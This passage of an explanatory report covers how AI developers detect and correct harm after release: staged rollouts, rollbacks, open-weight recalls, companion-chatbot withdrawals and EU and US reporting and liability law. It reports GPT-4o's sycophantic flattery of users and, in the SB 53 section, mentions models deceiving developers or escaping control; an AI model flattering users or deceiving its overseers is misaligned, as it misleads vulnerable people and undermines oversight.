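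| Share of users, for one week | Cases expected if nothing changed | Cases expected if the harm tripled | Alarm set at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1% | 88% |
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 18 | 1% | 99% |

In a week at 10%, the company almost certainly detects the change, but only after about 20 extra harmful conversations. Ten weeks at 1% would produce the same amount of evidence and the same 20 extra cases. The company can reduce the harm by spending a week at 1% and moving to 10% only if there is no alarm, which would cause about 15 extra cases on average. A week of full release would cause 200.

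These figures assume that staff recognise every case. If they recognise only half, a 10% rollout produces no more evidence than a 5% rollout in which they miss none. They would also have to lower the alarm threshold from 18 cases to 11, because at 18 they would detect the change only about a quarter of the time. Staff would also have to exclude the classifier's false alarms from the count, and the company's original classifier would produce about 1,000 a week in a 10% rollout.

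The formula also assumes that cases are independent. One distressed pupil might set off the alarm alone by having four harmful conversations in a week, so it is often better to count pupils than conversations. The company should choose at random which pupils get the new version and compare them with pupils who still have the old one in the same week, because exams could upset both groups.

A staged rollout can detect only the harm someone has decided to measure. OpenAI's A/B test was a small release of this kind, but it did not measure sycophancy in enough detail. A longer trial using the same metrics would probably have made the update look even better, because people kept coming back.

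### When the earlier version is not safe either

OpenAI's rollback restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote at the time that the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too flattering. But GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went back to a version that was still sycophantic, though less so than the one OpenAI had withdrawn.

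The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT in 2025, but did not establish how many involved GG or whether an older version would have helped. A company should test several earlier versions for the new harm before choosing which one to restore. OpenAI would have struggled to do this quickly because its test for sycophancy was still in development. Rolling back further can reduce the harm more, but users lose more improvements, so a company may prefer to restore the most recent earlier version and repair it.

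Slow harm is harder to correct by going back to an earlier version. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend because it was absurd. A month earlier, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. He asked colleagues to look into it, but the company did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

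If the tutoring chatbot gradually weakened pupils' algebra, a one-week rollout would not reveal it. By the time exam results did, the old version would be a year out of date, and restoring it would not teach pupils the algebra they had missed. One solution is to keep a randomly chosen 5% of schools on the old version for a school year, with their agreement, and compare results. Those schools would miss some improvements, though they should still get urgent safety repairs. Their continued use of the old version would also ensure that it still worked.

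A new version may also have fixed something dangerous. Suppose the memory update raises emotionally harmful conversations from 100 to 300 a week, but also reduces bad advice about asthma inhalers from 400 cases to 50. A rollback would prevent 200 emotionally harmful conversations a week but bring back 350 cases of bad medical advice. Since bad advice about an inhaler can kill a child, the company should keep the new version and turn memory off. If memory could not be turned off separately, engineers could restore the old version and add a filter for medical advice, after testing the two together. If the company released safety repairs separately from new features, it could reverse a feature without undoing a repair.

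### Knight Capital

A partial rollback can make things worse. The clearest example involves trading software, not AI. Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software update cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

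Knight was adding code to the system that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 engineers had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested Power Peg since. The new code also reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on.

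From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and no colleague checked the work. The rollout was staged, but the orders that the code was written for did not arrive until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not reveal the fault. That morning, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the marker switched on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. The system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

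Staff did not know the cause and tried to fix the problem while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers and incoming orders still carried the marker, so the seven began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. Knight had restored its old code while orders still used the marker with its new meaning. The same kind of mismatch could make an old tutoring model read a pupil's notes as her own message.

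Knight had also missed a warning. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. It also found that technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

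Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so it would have lost much less by disconnecting first and looking for the cause afterwards. The tutoring company's procedure could likewise require the head of child safety to take the tutor offline if harm continues after a rollback, or if engineers cannot confirm that every server is running the same version. The tutor would stay offline until they can confirm it.

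## Products that cannot be taken back, and withdrawals that do harm

Taking the tutor offline works in an emergency because the company runs the model on its own computers and few pupils would suffer from a weekend without it. If the company had published the model's files, it could not take the tutor away from anyone. If pupils had come to depend on the tutor, losing it could hurt them.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

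A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A developer that publishes them for anyone to download has no list of the copies and no connection to the computers that hold them. O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions they recommend "largely unenforceable" for such models. Some regulators can order a company to recall a product, but the company cannot delete files from computers that nobody can identify.

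The developer can still stop offering the files and ask other sites to do the same (delisting). It can also publish a warning about the fault or release a safer successor. These measures work best when users want a safe product. A business has good reason to replace a model that produces libel, but someone making abusive images will probably keep the old version because it lacks the new safeguards.

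Google faced this problem in November 2025 with Gemma, a family of open-weight models. Gemma had invented criminal allegations against US Senator Marsha Blackburn, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). It also supplied links to articles that did not exist. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers to try out models, but kept it available through its API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter* reported Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use the company had never intended.

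The removal addressed use by those casual users but did not change the copies people had already downloaded. In a letter of 19 November, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2025) said that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. That figure may count downloads rather than people, since one developer can download a model many times. Any app built on one of those copies could still repeat the allegation without Google or the senator finding out.

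### Should an irreversible release need stronger evidence?

The argument that it should has five premises:

1. Testing before release misses some harms.
2. A developer that runs the model itself can correct it after discovering a harm.
3. A developer that has published the weights cannot correct the copies, so the harm continues for as long as people use them.
4. The same hidden fault therefore does more damage in total if the weights are open.
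5. The more damage a mistake would do, the stronger the evidence of safety should be before release.

Suppose a hidden fault in the tutoring chatbot causes 100 harmful conversations a week. If the company runs the model itself and repairs it after four weeks, the fault causes 400 harmful conversations. If the company has published the model's files and people use them at the same rate for two years, the fault causes about 10,400, or 26 times as many. By the rule of three, the company would then need 260,000 test conversations without a failure, instead of 10,000, to put the same upper limit on the total harm.

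The second and third premises need qualifying. Control helps only if the developer uses it, and Character.AI took thirteen months after the first lawsuit to end open-ended chat for minors. People also stop using old models. If use of the tutoring files halved every six months, the total would eventually reach about 3,800, which is still more than nine times 400.

One benefit of open release is that outsiders who have the files can find faults that the developer would miss or hide, but finding a fault does not repair the copies other people already have. The developer could get some of the same scrutiny by first giving the files to a few researchers under contract, although it would then be choosing its own critics.

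Open weights also make users independent of the developer. A school that runs its own copy keeps its tutor if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or withdraws the model. This benefit is consistent with all five premises, so a developer has to weigh it against the possible damage.

One objection to the fourth premise is that similar models are already public, so abusers can get the same help elsewhere and holding back one more model prevents little harm. This is sound when the models are comparable for the harm in question, and it has some force for Gemma, since other models also invent allegations. But if each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last public model, every developer can call its own contribution small while the total danger keeps growing. The argument for stronger evidence is therefore most persuasive for severe harms that no public model yet makes easy.

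### Replika's sudden change

A developer that keeps control of its product can still do harm by changing it abruptly. Replika is an app whose users talk to an AI companion, and about half of them treat it as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning, so companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject".

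The authority had reason to worry. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), which examines complaints about the app, quotes a user who said the app kept sexualising them after they mentioned being a minor.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of the removal using 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems, with phrases such as "I want to die", rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%). The share is more informative than the count because people posted four times as often after the change. Negative posts did not become more common in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

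The timing makes it likely that the removal caused distress, but De Freitas and colleagues accept that this part of their work cannot prove it. Sixty-three posts is also a small number, and people who post in a fan community are probably more attached than most users.

They then ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined that an update had either left their companion unchanged or made it cold towards them. Some also read that they could return to the original. Among those who imagined a cold companion, average mourning on a 100-point scale was 51 without this option and 39 with it. Among those who imagined no change, the option raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. Because the losses were imagined, the results are only a rough guide to real ones.

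Replika restored the feature on 24 March for people who had signed up before February. A sign-up date does not show a user's age, so the company relied on its new age checks to keep children out. If it had built good checks earlier, it might have been able to remove the feature only for children.

### Comparing 30 disruptions

Replika's case was not unusual. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed or ended an AI companion. For 19 of them, the researchers used software to classify 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as a comparison to account for general trends. On average, signs of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the change, and expressions of grief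 became more intense.

The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary updates. Do and colleagues included a case only if users had lost access completely or the change had provoked a documented negative reaction. Two weeks is also too short to learn whether people recovered.

The researchers propose four risk factors that a company can check before it acts. The last column applies them to the tutoring company, if it decided to end memory for good:

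| Risk factor | Cases, of 30 | Ending the chatbot's memory |
|---|---|---|
| The change removes something that sustained the relationship | 22 | Yes: the chatbot would forget what pupils had confided |
| It affects people who may be especially vulnerable | 9 | Yes: many users are children |
| Users get no adequate notice | 20 | The company can prevent this |
| Users get no practical help, such as copies of their conversations | 22 | The company can prevent this |

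People's immediate reactions were worse on several measures when they lost part of the relationship, and also when they got no practical help. The company may be unable to avoid the loss, but it can always offer help. When Inflection turned away from its consumer chatbot, Pi, it let users export their conversations. After the maker of Moxie, a robot for children, ran out of money, it released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working.

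Advance notice also seems to help. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they knew that a conversation with an AI would end, especially if they were strongly attached to the AI.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, a few months after rolling back a flattering update to GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in most people's ChatGPT accounts. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch.

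Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who ran a creative business called losing the model without notice "a huge blow". Among posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The gap is uncertain because only 31 posts used such strong language. Still, it suggests that people objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to the new model.

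OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within 24 hours of withdrawing it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the model's warmth, and that newer models now let users adjust such qualities. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in October 2025, it is about 800,000 people.

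Users had 15 days' notice, and the protests were larger than before. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August and March. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 29% cited users' rights and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. These accounts wrote almost ten posts each on average, so they do not represent everyone who lost the model.

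The return gave people six more months to adapt, but it may also have encouraged some to hope that protest would work again. For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) closely read about 800 Reddit posts on the end of AI relationships. People who thought a change was reversible often got stuck trying to repair their companion, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, being able to go back to the old companion reduced mourning, but nobody told participants that it would later disappear again. A company that restores a model temporarily should therefore announce the end date when it does so.

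### Is attachment a reason to keep a product?

Some people treat attachment to a model as a sign that something is wrong. Wu notes that OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On this view, the protests were evidence for retiring GPT-4o. If companies kept every product that users could not bear to lose, the products that created the most dependence would be the hardest to remove.

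However, people also grieve when they lose things that are good for them. In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite car but less than a pet, and people don't usually take grief for a pet as evidence that pets are harmful. A company that treated all attachment as harm could also dismiss any user's complaint as a symptom of that attachment.

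One interviewee in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) named their emotional dependence on ChatGPT as their biggest concern, but also called GPT-5 "horrible" because it had no warmth. Distress after a withdrawal shows that a person relied on the product, but not whether their life was better or worse while they had it. That depends on such things as whether they still saw friends and could stop when they wanted to. The decision to keep or withdraw a product should be based on evidence of that kind. Attachment is a better guide to how quickly to withdraw it and how much help to offer.

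### Notice and fixed versions for business customers

A business that builds on a model depends on it in a different way. The school in an earlier example may have spent months writing instructions that make the tutoring model mark homework correctly, and a new model could interpret them differently. Many developers therefore offer versions that don't change, sometimes called snapshots, under dated names. Other names always point to the newest version.

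Customers need to know whether they are using a fixed version of a model or a name that always points to the current one. The name that gave businesses ChatGPT's current version of GPT-4o stopped working on 17 February 2026. According to Wu, the latest fixed version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, so businesses could not keep the model that ChatGPT users had known in 2025.

A frozen version keeps its faults as well as its strengths. If the tutoring company repaired the delete button only in its newest version, a school using last year's version would still have the old problem. The company should promise to change a frozen version only for urgent safety repairs, and should tell schools when it makes such a repair.

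For planned retirements, software engineers recommend marking a version as outdated, naming its replacement, and removing the old version only after customers have had time to move. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how OpenAI lets large customers use some older models for a limited period while they adapt. A school would need a notice period that avoids exams, so 90 days might be too short in March but ample in July.

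In an emergency, the developer has no time to give notice before it uses its contractual right to interrupt service, so the customer has to rely on its fallback. The contract should define an emergency, for instance as a credible risk of serious harm or a legal order, so that the developer can't use this right to push customers onto a more expensive model. It should also require the developer to give written reasons within a few days, and require any customer that holds its own copy of the weights to replace or delete it on request.

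### Nineteen days without two Claude models

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop any foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. It took both models offline the same day, AP reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company disabled the models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

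Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It complained that the order did not specify the security concern. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) later linked the ban to cybersecurity.

AP and Xinhua described the order and Anthropic's response, but not how customers coped. Most businesses had not used either model for long, because Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week and Mythos was open to few customers. A company that had switched to Fable on the Wednesday could probably return to the model it had used the day before. One that had deleted its old instructions, or promised its own customers something only Fable could do, was in a worse position. Customers would find it much harder to lose a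 model they had used for a year.

An older model from the same developer is an adequate backup when an order names only two models, but not if an order, a bankruptcy or a break-in stops everything the developer runs. A hospital should therefore keep a second supplier, an open-weight model on its own computers or a procedure that staff can follow without AI. Each option costs money and needs its own safety tests, so a school might reasonably decide that teachers can mark homework by hand for a fortnight.

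### What to settle before release

Before it releases the memory feature, the tutoring company can set out in each school's contract how the school would stop using the product. The school would receive its lesson plans in a format other software can read, and would name a fallback. Once a term, a teacher would use the fallback for a day. If marking takes twice as long, the school can decide in advance which homework to drop if it has to switch.

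The company should phase memory out gradually for pupils who depend on the chatbot, unless memory would cause too much harm in the meantime. Suppose that memory causes 10 serious crises a week, and that removing it overnight would cause 60 more at once. Phasing it out evenly over four weeks would cause about 30 crises, with about 20 from memory itself during that time and perhaps 10 from its loss. If memory were causing 40 crises a week, phasing it out would cause about 90, compared with 60 from removing it overnight, so the company should remove it overnight. The company will not know these numbers precisely, but the clinician on its advisory panel can help estimate them before anyone is under pressure.

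When a company withdraws a chatbot gradually, pupils should know the date and the reason, have a person to talk to, and be able to save what they want from their conversations. The company should also test how the chatbot answers questions about the change. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a user who had lost GPT-4o reports that GPT-5 itself said the two were not the same. A lonely twelve-year-old might take such an answer very badly.

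Some schools may ask for the model's files so they can run the tutor themselves. The company could publish a smaller model that only sets algebra exercises, once years of use have revealed most of its faults. It should not release the files of the model with memory, because it expects that it may have to turn memory off.

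## What the law requires once harm appears

So far, the tutoring company has set its own thresholds and notice periods. The law adds duties to monitor a product after release, report harm, correct or recall the product, warn people, and compensate those it has hurt. As of December 2026, these duties depend heavily on where a developer's users live and how the law classifies its product, and some of the most important European duties have not yet taken effect.

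The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, calls a developer a "provider" and puts the heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as hiring, policing or education, or because it is a safety part of a product such as a medical device. A tutor that only answers questions probably falls outside both groups. But the education category includes systems meant to evaluate what pupils have learned and use the results to steer their learning. The tutoring chatbot does something very close to that when it uses its memory to choose the next exercise.

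### Watching a released product

Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance, following a written plan. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Article 72 does not prescribe a method of analysis. Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

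The same amendments make it hard to say whether this duty binds anybody yet. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the amendments postponed most of the duties in the Act's Chapter III. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose and 2 August 2028 for safety parts of products. Article 72 is in a different chapter, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats monitoring and incident reporting as applicable to some systems since 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter, and until they apply, Article 72 probably covers few systems or none.

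High-risk systems released before the new dates are also exempt from most of the Act's rules unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include a tutor for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until then, the tutoring company would have a reason to delay a thorough safety redesign, because it could bring the product under those rules.

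Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can serve as the basis for many products. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply, including by monitoring them after release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities a company must assign under the code: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that the system works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, under the oversight of its management bodies. This requirement addresses the complaint that OpenAI's safety committee had no publicly known staff of its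 own.

### Reporting harm

An incident is serious under the AI Act if it leads to any of four results listed in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025): death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The link can be indirect, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The tutoring company would therefore have to report a pupil's suicide attempt if memory had probably contributed to it, but would not have to report a gradual decline in algebra.

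The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning about it. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A customer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider. Under the draft guidance, the customer must report the incident itself if the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

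Two American states have reporting laws for developers of frontier models, the ones that take the most computing power to train. The main deadlines compare as follows:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | Probably covers few systems or none until December 2027 |
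| EU code of practice | Serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 after a death; 5 for a serious security breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Applies to developers that signed it |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" with a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident with a frontier model | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |

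*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, gives the same deadlines as the code and adds that developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The American laws target disasters. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death caused by the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally qualify. Mengesha and colleagues add that neither state requires public disclosure, and that nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. As of May 2026, they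 knew of no other jurisdiction that specifically required reports of AI incidents.

California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, deals with everyday harm from companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made, although this number is a poor measure of how many users came to harm.

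The memory update could bring the tutoring chatbot under this law, which defines a companion chatbot as one capable of meeting a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The definition concerns what the chatbot can do, so it could apply even though the company sells the chatbot as homework help. The board itself has listed children's emotional dependence on the chatbot as a possible harm.

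Regulators can also demand information that no law required a company to report. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered both companies to hand over documents in a consumer-protection inquiry. The agency reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It is using its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. Under that power, it could act against a company that advertised its chatbot as safe for children despite contrary evidence in its own figures, even if the company had broken no AI law.

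### Correcting and recalling

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its customers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The amendments postponed these duties to the same 2027 and 2028 dates.

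The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall fit software reasonably well. Withdrawal means stopping a system from reaching the market, and recall means getting it back from customers, taking it out of service or disabling it (amended text in Osborne Clarke, 2026). The tutoring company would be withdrawing its chatbot if it stopped supplying new schools. It would be recalling the chatbot if it turned it off in schools that already use it, even though those schools would return nothing.

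Two of these duties can conflict. Article 20 requires immediate correction, but after reporting a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. The tutoring company's off switch solves most of this problem because it automatically saves a copy of the evidence.

American law imposes no general duty on companies to recall AI products. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American injury law that courts often follow, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order made under a statute or regulation requires the recall, or if the seller starts a recall voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. Without this limit, every safety improvement could oblige a manufacturer to recall all its older models. However, the rule can make a careless voluntary recall legally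 riskier than no recall. If the tutoring company announced a recall of the memory feature but forgot the schools' own apps, a pupil harmed through one of those apps could sue over the incomplete recall.

These rules assume that the seller has parted with the product. A chatbot's developer supplies it again every day, so instead of these rules, a court might reasonably apply the ordinary duty not to supply a defective product.

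### Waymo's school-bus recall

American carmakers have a statutory duty to recall vehicles with safety defects. A manufacturer that finds a defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. The repair can be a software update.

In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's driverless taxis kept passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The federal agency had already opened an investigation after a similar case in Atlanta. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December. Because Waymo controls the cars' software, it had updated them all before filing, and none had to be taken to a garage.

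The district recorded more violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo refused. Suspending service for those few hours a day would have contained the danger while engineers worked on a repair.

The public notice is the part of this system that would be useful for chatbots. It describes the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy, so outsiders can compare the promised repair with what happens on the road, as Austin's schools did. OpenAI's 2025 rollback of GPT-4o involved far more people, but no American law required such a notice, and OpenAI published a detailed explanation by choice.

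### Getting changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach to products that keep changing. A manufacturer of medical AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA approves it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application each time.

The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For software that finds fractures in X-rays, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners. Before release, each new version would have to find at least as many fractures as the old one, without more false alarms, on images that engineers never use for training. To make the software detect tumours as well, the manufacturer would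 need a new review.

This approach works best when everyone can agree in advance what counts as an improvement. A radiologist, for example, can check whether a fracture is there. The approach would suit the tutoring chatbot's marking of algebra much better than its memory, because there is no agreed test for whether a chatbot is becoming too important to a lonely child. A plan also protects people only from the failures it tests for, so OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update might well have passed its tests.

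### Warning people

A duty to warn is easier to satisfy than a duty to recall, and American law imposes it more often. Under the Restatement, a seller must warn people after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so. Four conditions matter:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- it can identify the people at risk and can assume they don't know about the danger
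- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Lawnmower manufacturers often fail the second condition because they don't know who owns their machines. The tutoring company has an account for every pupil who uses its website and can show a message at the next login, so it would have little excuse for not warning them once it had good evidence of harm. Pupils who use a school's own app are harder to reach, and the company would have to rely on the school.

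These conditions also suit third parties poorly. The girl whose classmate reads her private remarks has an account, but a woman in a faked image usually has no connection with the company that made the image generator. Banning the product protects her better. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that generate sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. This ban is one of the few parts of the 2026 amendments that made the Act stricter.

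### Compensation in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products released that day covered by neither the old rules nor the new ones. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

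Developers of software, including AI, count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells another company's AI agent under its own brand is also liable for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. A publisher that put its own name on the tutoring chatbot would therefore risk liability too. Psychological harm counts if doctors recognise it as a medical condition, so a pupil with depression might have a claim, but one who was only lonely would not.

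According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer can ordinarily defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the cause is within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates.

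If the tutoring chatbot is safe when a school buys it in January 2027 but an update in March adds the fault in the delete button, the company is responsible for that fault. If the company then repairs the fault only in its newest version, it is also responsible for harm to pupils on the older version, because it could have sent them the repair. The company would be liable in the same way for a rollback that brought back bad advice about asthma inhalers.

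The rule makes sense for products that developers run themselves, but it works less well for open weights. A developer that has given up control can still be liable for defects that existed at release, but it faces less liability for failing to make repairs afterward. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. The strongest continuing duty therefore falls on developers who can still correct their products, even though a product that can't be corrected after release can do more damage.

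The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* describes rules that will lighten the burden of proof for injured people and allow a liability period of up to 25 years when symptoms emerge slowly. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if it refuses.

Other losses remain harder to recover. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring claims based on a company's fault, including for discrimination. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that by late October the parliament's centrist parties were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

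### Is a chatbot a product?

In the United States, liability for harm from a chatbot depends largely on whether a court treats the chatbot as a product or a service. The seller of a defective product can be liable without having been careless, while someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. Software has never clearly belonged to either category.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, let most of the claims go ahead in the suit that Sewell Setzer's mother brought against Character.AI. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution. The case then settled, so no jury or appeals court tested her reasoning.

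Her distinction would be hard to apply to the tutoring chatbot. If the chatbot keeps reminding a pupil that she feels worthless, her family could blame the design of its memory, which selects painful remarks and brings them up again. The company could answer that the family's complaint is about the chatbot's words. The family's argument seems stronger, because engineers could change what the memory selects without forbidding the chatbot to express any particular idea.

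The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California that August. They claim that ChatGPT was defective and that the company was negligent. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that Adam broke its terms of use. The combined mental health cases in California could decide how far product law applies to ChatGPT in that state, and OpenAI's request to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits may produce a federal ruling on the same question. Even if courts apply product law, families must still prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, which is difficult when the person was already ill.

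Under SB 243, anyone injured by a breach of the law's rules on companion chatbots can sue the operator for their losses or $1,000 per breach, whichever is greater, whether or not the chatbot is a product.

### What 480 incidents showed

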